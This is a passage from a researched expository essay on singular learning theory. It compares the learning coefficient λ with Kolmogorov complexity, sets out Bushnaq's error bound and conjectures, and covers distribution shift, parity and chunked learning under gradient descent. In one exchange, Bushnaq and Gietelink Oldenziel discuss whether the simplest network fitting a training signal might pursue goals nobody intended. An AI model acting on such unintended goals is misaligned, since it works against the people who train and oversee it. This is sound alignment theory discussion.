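Suppose the table has room for M states and N symbols. It has M·N rows, and each row has M + N free parameters. A program that uses only M′ states and N′ symbols never consults the other rows, so their parameters have no effect. At most (M + N)·M′·N′ parameters can matter, and each contributes at most 1/2 to λ. This gives their Theorem 4.1:

λ ≤ ½(M + N)·c,

where c is the smallest value of M′·N′ among programs that solve the problem. It serves as their version of K. With room for 10 states and 10 symbols there are 2,000 parameters, and an ordinary model would have λ = 1,000. If 3 states and 4 symbols are enough, λ is at most 120.

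Clift and colleagues also estimated λ for a small task, deciding whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The model had 30 parameters, so λ would have been 15 if all of them had counted in full. A family of exact solutions gave an upper bound of 8. The sampled estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on string length and sampling temperature, and Clift and colleagues meant them only as rough checks. They described λ as the more refined measure, because it depends on how a program uses each symbol and state as well as on how many it uses.

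Murfet therefore told Bushnaq that "(sort of)" K-complexity was a bit misleading. Bushnaq agreed, offering the "(sort of)" as a weak defence. He had been thinking of how K changes between two universal machines. You can always run one machine's program on the other through a simulator, but the shortest program on the new machine probably works more directly. Similarly, a network might compute a function without simulating a universal machine, and its λ could then be well below what his construction implied.

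λ is also a rate, whereas K is a total number of bits. In the same exchange, Murfet described the one general link he knew between λ and the complexity of a network's own parameters. If you start from a setting whose loss is within some tolerance of the minimum, and ignore what it took to find it, then each time you halve the tolerance you need about λ more bits to specify the better setting. With λ = 20, making the tolerance a thousand times smaller takes about 200 bits. This is only an upper bound on description length, since there may be a shorter way to specify the final setting.

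### The storage problem

Bushnaq's provisional bound was also very loose. For a transformer of width 1,024, the factor 9/2 + 5D/2 is 2,564.5, so his construction fixes more than 2,500 parameters to store one bit of program. With 16-bit parameters, each program bit adds about 41,000 bits to the error bound, so a 1,000-bit program adds 41 million. Guessing 50% for every yes-or-no label gives an error of at most one bit per label, so the bound is no better than guessing until there are more than 41 million labels. If (log n)/2 does replace f, the same construction allows λ to be as high as about 1,280 for each program bit.

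He called the construction "stupidly inefficient" and hoped to bring the factor down to 1, though he had no proof. At first he had thought it might be easy to use less than one effective parameter per program bit, because a real number can hold any number of bits, but it turned out not to be easy.

Much of the trouble comes from neurons that the program doesn't need. In the scheme he described, a ReLU neuron stores each bit. If the program is short, some neurons are left over, and they must not disturb the computation. A very negative bias keeps such a neuron switched off, and its other weights can then take almost any value. But the bias has to stay very negative, and the incoming weights must not grow large enough to overcome it, whereas spare bits in the padding argument can take any value.

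Small restrictions add up across a large network. Suppose each spare neuron is harmless for only a quarter of its possible settings. Restricting a neuron to those settings takes 2 bits, so restricting a million spare neurons takes 2 million bits, however short the program is. In February, Bushnaq treated the restriction as a minor correction that would matter less at higher precision, but by September he described it as the obstacle to the proof.

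### The two conjectures

In *From SLT to AIT*, published in September 2025, Bushnaq proved the claims about programs, which correspond to the first four in the sketch. He expected hardly any of that part to be new. He also proved an error bound for Bayesian learning on networks that doesn't involve universal machines. He replaced claims 5 and 6 with two conjectures about how well programs and networks can stand in for each other.

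Conjecture 1 is that bounded induction over programs can match any function a given network can represent. The extra error would be at most the length of the function's specification in the network's parameter space, plus the length of a program that simulates the network. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

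Conjecture 2 is the reverse claim, that a Bayesian learner using a network would match any program that a bounded universal machine can run, with an extra error of the program's length plus the number of bits needed to build the machine inside the network. This is the conjecture that would explain why networks generalise, but Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for networks in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves like one over programs. Skalse's polynomial machine is also a good reason to doubt this.

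The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine. Bushnaq originally thought this ability would be enough, but his attempts with looped transformers kept producing the unwanted factor in front of the program length. Either a cleverer construction would work, or the architecture needs some further property he hasn't identified. When a reader suggested recurrent networks, he said he had not tried them.

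In December 2025, Bushnaq added a note to the top of *Proof idea* saying that a newer post had superseded it and that the sketch "contains many mistakes".

### Later work on programs and λ

Murfet has continued to work with noisy Turing machines. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025, revised September 2026), Murfet and Troiani study how the loss around a program depends on the program's internal workings. They ask what happens if the simulating machine misreads one entry of the table once. For each entry and input, they count the single misreadings that would change the answer. To second order, the curvature for two entries is the average over inputs of the product of their counts. Bushnaq's 2022 formula for broad basins has the same form, but uses derivatives of the network's output instead of counts.

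They worked this out by hand for one program that looks for an A, run for two steps on six short strings. Of the 30 possible changes to the table, 24 have no effect at second order. Two combinations of the remaining six also cancel out, leaving four curved directions. In general, two programs that compute the same function have the same K, but they can have different geometry around them and so different values of λ. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would then prefer one over the other even though their predictions are identical.

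Murfet had suggested to Bushnaq that error correction could bring λ below the number of bits in use. A program that still gives the right answer after a few misreadings has a flatter loss around it. An earlier version of the paper stated that if a program corrects every combination of up to C errors, then λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)), compared with the usual d/2. But an error in writing the final state comes too late for any program to correct. The revised version therefore applies the bound only when errors are limited to a chosen set of entries, and gives no result for λ when they can occur anywhere. In the example, limiting errors to the 24 harmless entries gives a bound of 6 instead of 12. Error correction also needs extra code, which tends to raise λ, so it remains unclear whether a longer but more robust program can have a lower λ than a shorter one.

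Murfet and Troiani also soften Murfet's original objection to Bushnaq. They expect terms smaller than λ log n may matter a lot when the hypotheses are programs, and they see λ as a starting point for the theory. A prior that depends on K would add one of these terms.

λ also has nothing like K's independence from the choice of machine. One could build a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running it, and the geometry would then not reflect how that part works. Murfet and Troiani know of no theorem limiting such differences and are unsure how to formulate one. Unused bits often give free directions in other continuous versions of a universal machine too, so upper bounds like Theorem 4.1 should be fairly common. But Murfet and Troiani expect most such versions to have no deeper relation between the geometry and a program's structure. A transformer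 that simulates a universal machine is a different continuous version from theirs, so their finer results may not carry over to it.

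## Does the theory hold for new kinds of data and for gradient descent?

Watanabe's theorems assume that each data point comes independently from one fixed distribution. They therefore don't guarantee how well a network trained to recognise animals in outdoor photographs will do on indoor ones, an example Bushnaq used in *From SLT to AIT*. *From SLT to AIT* removed the assumption by adapting the error bound for Solomonoff induction to neural networks. Bushnaq has since written about another limit of the theory: it describes Bayesian learners, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent.

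### A bound for any sequence of inputs

The bound concerns a network that receives inputs one at a time and gives a probability for a yes-or-no label. A Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of parameter space and updates after seeing each label. Its error on a label is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that label, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit.

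Choose any setting of the parameters, w*, as a reference network, and any tolerance ε. Some other settings will match the reference closely, in that their log-probabilities stay within ε bits of its own on every possible input. Bushnaq defines

C(w*, ε) = log₂(volume of the whole prior region / volume of the matching settings).

C is the number of bits it takes to specify the reference network to within the tolerance. The proof has three steps:

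1. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, the probability it gives to a whole sequence of n labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that all the individual settings give to that sequence.
2. Dropping every setting that doesn't match the reference can only lower this average. The matching settings make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior, so the average is at least 2^(−C) times the lowest probability among them.
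3. Each matching setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the reference network's probability, and therefore gives the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the reference's.

Taking negative logarithms gives

learner's total error ≤ reference network's total error + nε + C.

This holds for any sequence of inputs and any n. Averaging over the labels gives Bushnaq's version, which is about expected error. The argument also works for other priors, such as Gaussian ones.

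For example, a network might have ten weights, each uniform on [−1, 1], of which four must be within ±0.01 of their correct values and the other six have no effect. Each of the four has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in its range, which adds 6.64 bits to C, so C is 26.6 bits. If all ten weights had to be this precise, C would be 66.4 bits.

You can choose ε to make the bound as tight as possible. Suppose that ±0.01 in the four weights corresponds to an ε of 0.001 bits, and that the two shrink in proportion. With 10,000 data points, nε is 10 bits, and the learner can lose at most 36.6 bits more than the reference. Halving ε cuts nε by 5 bits but adds one bit for each of the four weights, so the bound falls to 35.6 bits. Halving ε again raises the bound to 37.1 bits. With more data, the best ε is smaller. This is why standard SLT, which deals with the limit of infinite data, takes the tolerance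 to zero.

### Worst case and average

C resembles the volume that defines the learning coefficient, λ, but it is stricter. SLT's volume contains the settings whose average error over the training distribution is small, whereas C counts only settings that stay close to the reference network on every input, including kinds of input that never came up in training. In the example, suppose four of the weights matter for outdoor photographs and the other six matter only for indoor ones. If the settings only have to match the network on outdoor photographs, those six weights can take any value, and specifying the network takes 26.6 bits. It takes 66.4 bits if they have to match on both kinds.

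Requiring a match on every possible input can also make the bound useless. If inputs to a simple logistic model can be arbitrarily large, a tiny change in a weight can change the log-probabilities by any amount. No region of positive volume then matches the reference, so C is infinite. Bushnaq allows the user to exclude inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. This can make C smaller, but it requires knowing something about the future data.

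Some of the bound's looseness is unrelated to new kinds of data. At the best ε, the bound in the four-weight example grows by about four bits each time the amount of data doubles, while Watanabe's formula, with λ = 2 for four ordinary weights, grows by only two. They differ because log-probabilities change in proportion to a small error in a weight, while the average loss around a perfect fit changes with the square of that error.

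Nobody can yet determine C from a trained network. Bushnaq asks whether C grows in proportion to log(1/ε) when ε is small, which would give a counterpart of λ for any kind of data. He also wonders whether researchers could estimate this counterpart with the sampling methods they already use for λ. A solution that works on all inputs also works on the training distribution, but the reverse is often false, so he expects the counterpart to be larger than λ, though he doesn't know by how much.

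### Errors after the shift

The bound limits the total error of a learner that keeps updating, and all of that error may come after the data change. Suppose outdoor training has already settled the four outdoor weights in the example. The six indoor weights can still add 39.9 bits of error, enough for six mistakes in which the learner gave the right answer a 1 in 100 chance. A Bayesian learner would see the correct label after each mistake and adjust. A network frozen after training doesn't adjust, so it could make the same mistake on every indoor photograph. Low average error in training is good evidence of low error on new data only if those data come from the old distribution. After a shift, the bound doesn't directly limit a frozen network's error.

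The bound compares the learner with a reference network that does well on both kinds of data. Before the shift, however, the learner may settle on a simpler network that fits the outdoor photographs equally well but fails indoors.

Bushnaq made a related point about the goals of AI systems in an exchange with the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. Gietelink Oldenziel had described AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, as a free energy trade-off. In his description, training favours minds that behave well, while the number of possible minds favours a random one. He said that pessimists such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the second effect is stronger.

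Bushnaq replied that randomness has almost nothing to do with the MIRI argument. Even if training sampled from the Bayesian posterior, and a single basin had the lowest learning coefficient, with every setting in it implementing the same algorithm, he would not expect the result to be any more aligned by default. The simplest fit to the training signal might have goals that relate to the signal in ways nobody can foresee, and the outcome looks like a random draw only because people don't know which training leads to which goals. Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that the simplest fit might be misaligned and said he probably shouldn't have used the term "free energy". He still thought a numerical trade-off between complexity and accuracy, some elaboration of Watanabe's formula, might describe what training produces. Bushnaq's objection applies to that too, since a formula for which solution training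 produces does not predict how that solution will behave on new data.

### Exact singularities and real networks

Vaintrob doubts that the standard theory describes even Bayesian learning well in networks of realistic size. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the theory's predictions hold if the network stays fixed and the data grow without limit. But Watanabe's formula gives an unusually low λ only where the loss is exactly flat to second order in some direction. Almost any small imperfection, such as a smooth function that the network can only approximate, gives that direction a slight curvature. In the limit, even a slight curvature makes the direction contribute fully to λ. Only the exact symmetries of the architecture escape this, so the theory predicts nearly the same λ as for an ordinary model. The smaller values that researchers measure must therefore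 be an effect of finite data.

The first of Vaintrob's two examples is a published analysis of networks that learn addition modulo a number. It uses mean-field theory, a physics method for systems with very many parts. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its incoming weights at random from a fixed distribution, and experiments confirm this. The leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, which has to be calculated by numerical integration. In SLT that term would come from the geometry around a single solution, and λ would be a rational number.

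The other example is a learner that must find two matrices whose product equals a given matrix W, as in LoRA, a technique that approximates large weight matrices by products of thinner ones. The free energy depends on W's singular values, which measure how strongly W acts in each of its principal directions. SLT makes a distinctive prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and there is a clear gap between zero and the rest. In real networks, most of them fall off smoothly, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th value, with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 10th value is 0.40, the 100th 0.16 and the 1,000th 0.06. Treating everything after the 100th as zero isn't justified, because the 101st is less than half a percent smaller than the 100th, and any amount of data large enough to resolve one also resolves the other. Vaintrob reports that the SLT prediction is wrong even about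 how fast the free energy grows. He left out much of the mathematics and admits that the step from this problem to LoRA in practice is sketchy.

Bushnaq sees value in the research done under the name of SLT. He admires Timaeus's experiments, and with Nina Panickssery he found that estimates of λ track the description length of what a network has learned about modular addition, both in networks that generalise and in networks that memorise. He argues that these results depend on general links between statistical physics and learning, and that people are wrong to present them as confirming a theory about exact singularities.

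This criticism applies less to Bushnaq's own tools than to λ itself. He and his co-authors had already adopted Vaintrob's suggestion to measure λ at a finite loss scale, and the September 2025 bound doesn't involve a limit. It holds for 100 data points as well as for a billion, but without a formula for C it can't be used to predict how much data a network needs.

### Parity and learning stories

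All of this concerns a learner that weighs every parameter setting. In the chat that became *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Hänni and Vaintrob objected that gradient descent is a local learner, which uses information only from near the current parameters. Evolution is also a local learner, and Hänni pointed out that it has had trouble producing the wheel, even though the wheel is a simple idea.

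Their clearest example is parity. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in ten hidden positions is odd or even. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten positions. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so a learner that kept track of every choice would need about 44 examples, or slightly more. Linear algebra can find the positions without checking every choice, because each example is a linear equation in binary arithmetic. But a learner that has found nine of the positions predicts no better than one that has found none, since the tenth bit flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which positions are correct.

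Parity also shows that Bushnaq's bound can't hold for gradient descent in general. If a network can represent the rule, C is finite, and a Bayesian learner's total error stays limited apart from the small nε term. But a network trained by gradient descent that never learns the rule loses about a bit on every label, so its total error keeps growing.

Vaintrob concluded that a solution needs a "learning story", a path of improvements leading to it from a typical starting point. He thought training favours degenerate solutions, but only among those close to what the network has already learned. In his view, gradient descent could not reach the solution that the Bayesian prior favours in any interesting real-world case, though it may reach a different one indirectly. For instance, a network that had already learned language and logic could solve parity in a reasonable time, but not in the most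 efficient way. He also thought that the path of learning explains why networks are modular, and that the solutions they find are often more modular than the best ones. If so, Bushnaq's argument from degeneracy to modularity leaves out the main cause.

Bushnaq agreed that what gradient descent can find matters a lot. He said the slides under discussion were props for a small internal talk at Apollo and gave a "simplified 0-th order toy story". But he defended local search against the example of the wheel. Instead of trying random designs, a person who wants to build a car might first imagine a world where wheels turn without engines, find something that works there, and return to the real problem from a better starting point. Each step can be local even if the whole path isn't, and the rules for choosing what to think about next can be learned habits.

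Hänni also doubted whether Bayesian learning on networks generalises as well as deep learning, though he said he lacked good evidence either way. He suspected that very wide networks generalise badly, and speculated that they fail to learn intermediate variables, so nothing in them corresponds to the inner gates of a circuit. Ordinary deep learning can learn some of these variables, and might do better than the Bayesian ideal in this respect.

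### Learning in chunks

Hänni had already argued in 2024 that the path matters, in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, posted as kh. He imagines a loss landscape with two craters that look identical near the bottom, but only one has a valley leading into it. Far more starting points lead to that crater than to the isolated one. Reaching the isolated crater requires fixing two parameters at once, whereas in the valley the learner can lower the loss by fixing one and then fix the other. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures only the shape of the bottom, so it can't distinguish the two craters.

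He cites work on leap complexity that makes this precise in a toy setting. With inputs of ±1, the product x₁x₂x₃ is a parity, and a learner has to discover all three variables together. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ looks more complicated but is easier to learn, because each term introduces only one new variable. The largest number of new variables a learner has to discover at once determines how hard the function is to learn.

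By January 2026, Bushnaq had put a similar argument in terms of λ. John Wentworth (2025) wrote in *The Plan* that SLT gives "the right mental picture" for what it means for a network to learn something. Bushnaq replied in a comment that this was probably wrong. He wrote that standard SLT describes a toy case, and that real minds probably use local learning because it takes far less computation.

Suppose a solution has k effective parameters and does nothing useful until all of them are in place. A local learner can then only wander until it hits the solution by luck, which takes about e^(ck) steps for some constant c that depends on the algorithm. If the learner can instead acquire the solution in chunks, each of which lowers the loss by itself, the total time depends mainly on the largest chunk. Bushnaq's example is a solution with 120 effective parameters. The network first learns two independent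 chunks of 50 and then one of 30 that joins them. (These add up to 130, but the estimate hardly depends on the total.) If each extra parameter doubles the search time, the figures are:

| How the network learns the solution | Steps |
|---|---|
| All 120 parameters at once | about 10³⁶ |
| Chunks of 50, 50 and 30 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Twelve chunks of 10 | about 12,000 |

The last row extends his example to show how much depends on the size of the steps. A Bayesian learner would treat all three cases alike if the final solutions had the same loss and the same volume around them.

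Bushnaq expects the time to reach a solution to depend mostly on the passages that connect its basin to the rest of the landscape. A large chunk has a very narrow entrance, exponentially narrower than that of a small chunk. He thinks the geometry of these passages, as well as that of the basin, determines what a network can learn.

He warned that he hadn't "actually worked this out in math properly or tested it". The argument also needs a way to identify chunks in advance. If partial progress on a chunk lowers the loss, the chunk counts as several smaller ones, so one could otherwise explain any learning time afterwards by choosing suitable chunk sizes. Leap complexity avoids this problem because one can calculate it from the function before training, but only for simple functions in a simplified setting.

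Supporters of SLT don't see local learning as a refutation. Simon-Pepin Lehalleur replied to Hänni's notes on behalf of developmental interpretability, the programme that uses SLT to study how structure forms during training. He called the two views broadly compatible, and didn't think anyone had claimed, at least for a long time, that gradient descent behaves like Watanabe's Bayesian learner outside toy models. He expects the geometry of the loss landscape to control which structures develop and when, with the LLC as the most important measure but not the only one. Murfet was similarly modest when he defended the Bayesian theory in his reply to Skalse. Hänni, who is less patient with this approach, thinks the existing formalisms capture only preliminary toy cases, and that researchers would learn more from ten or so well-understood small models than from developing any of those formalisms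 further.
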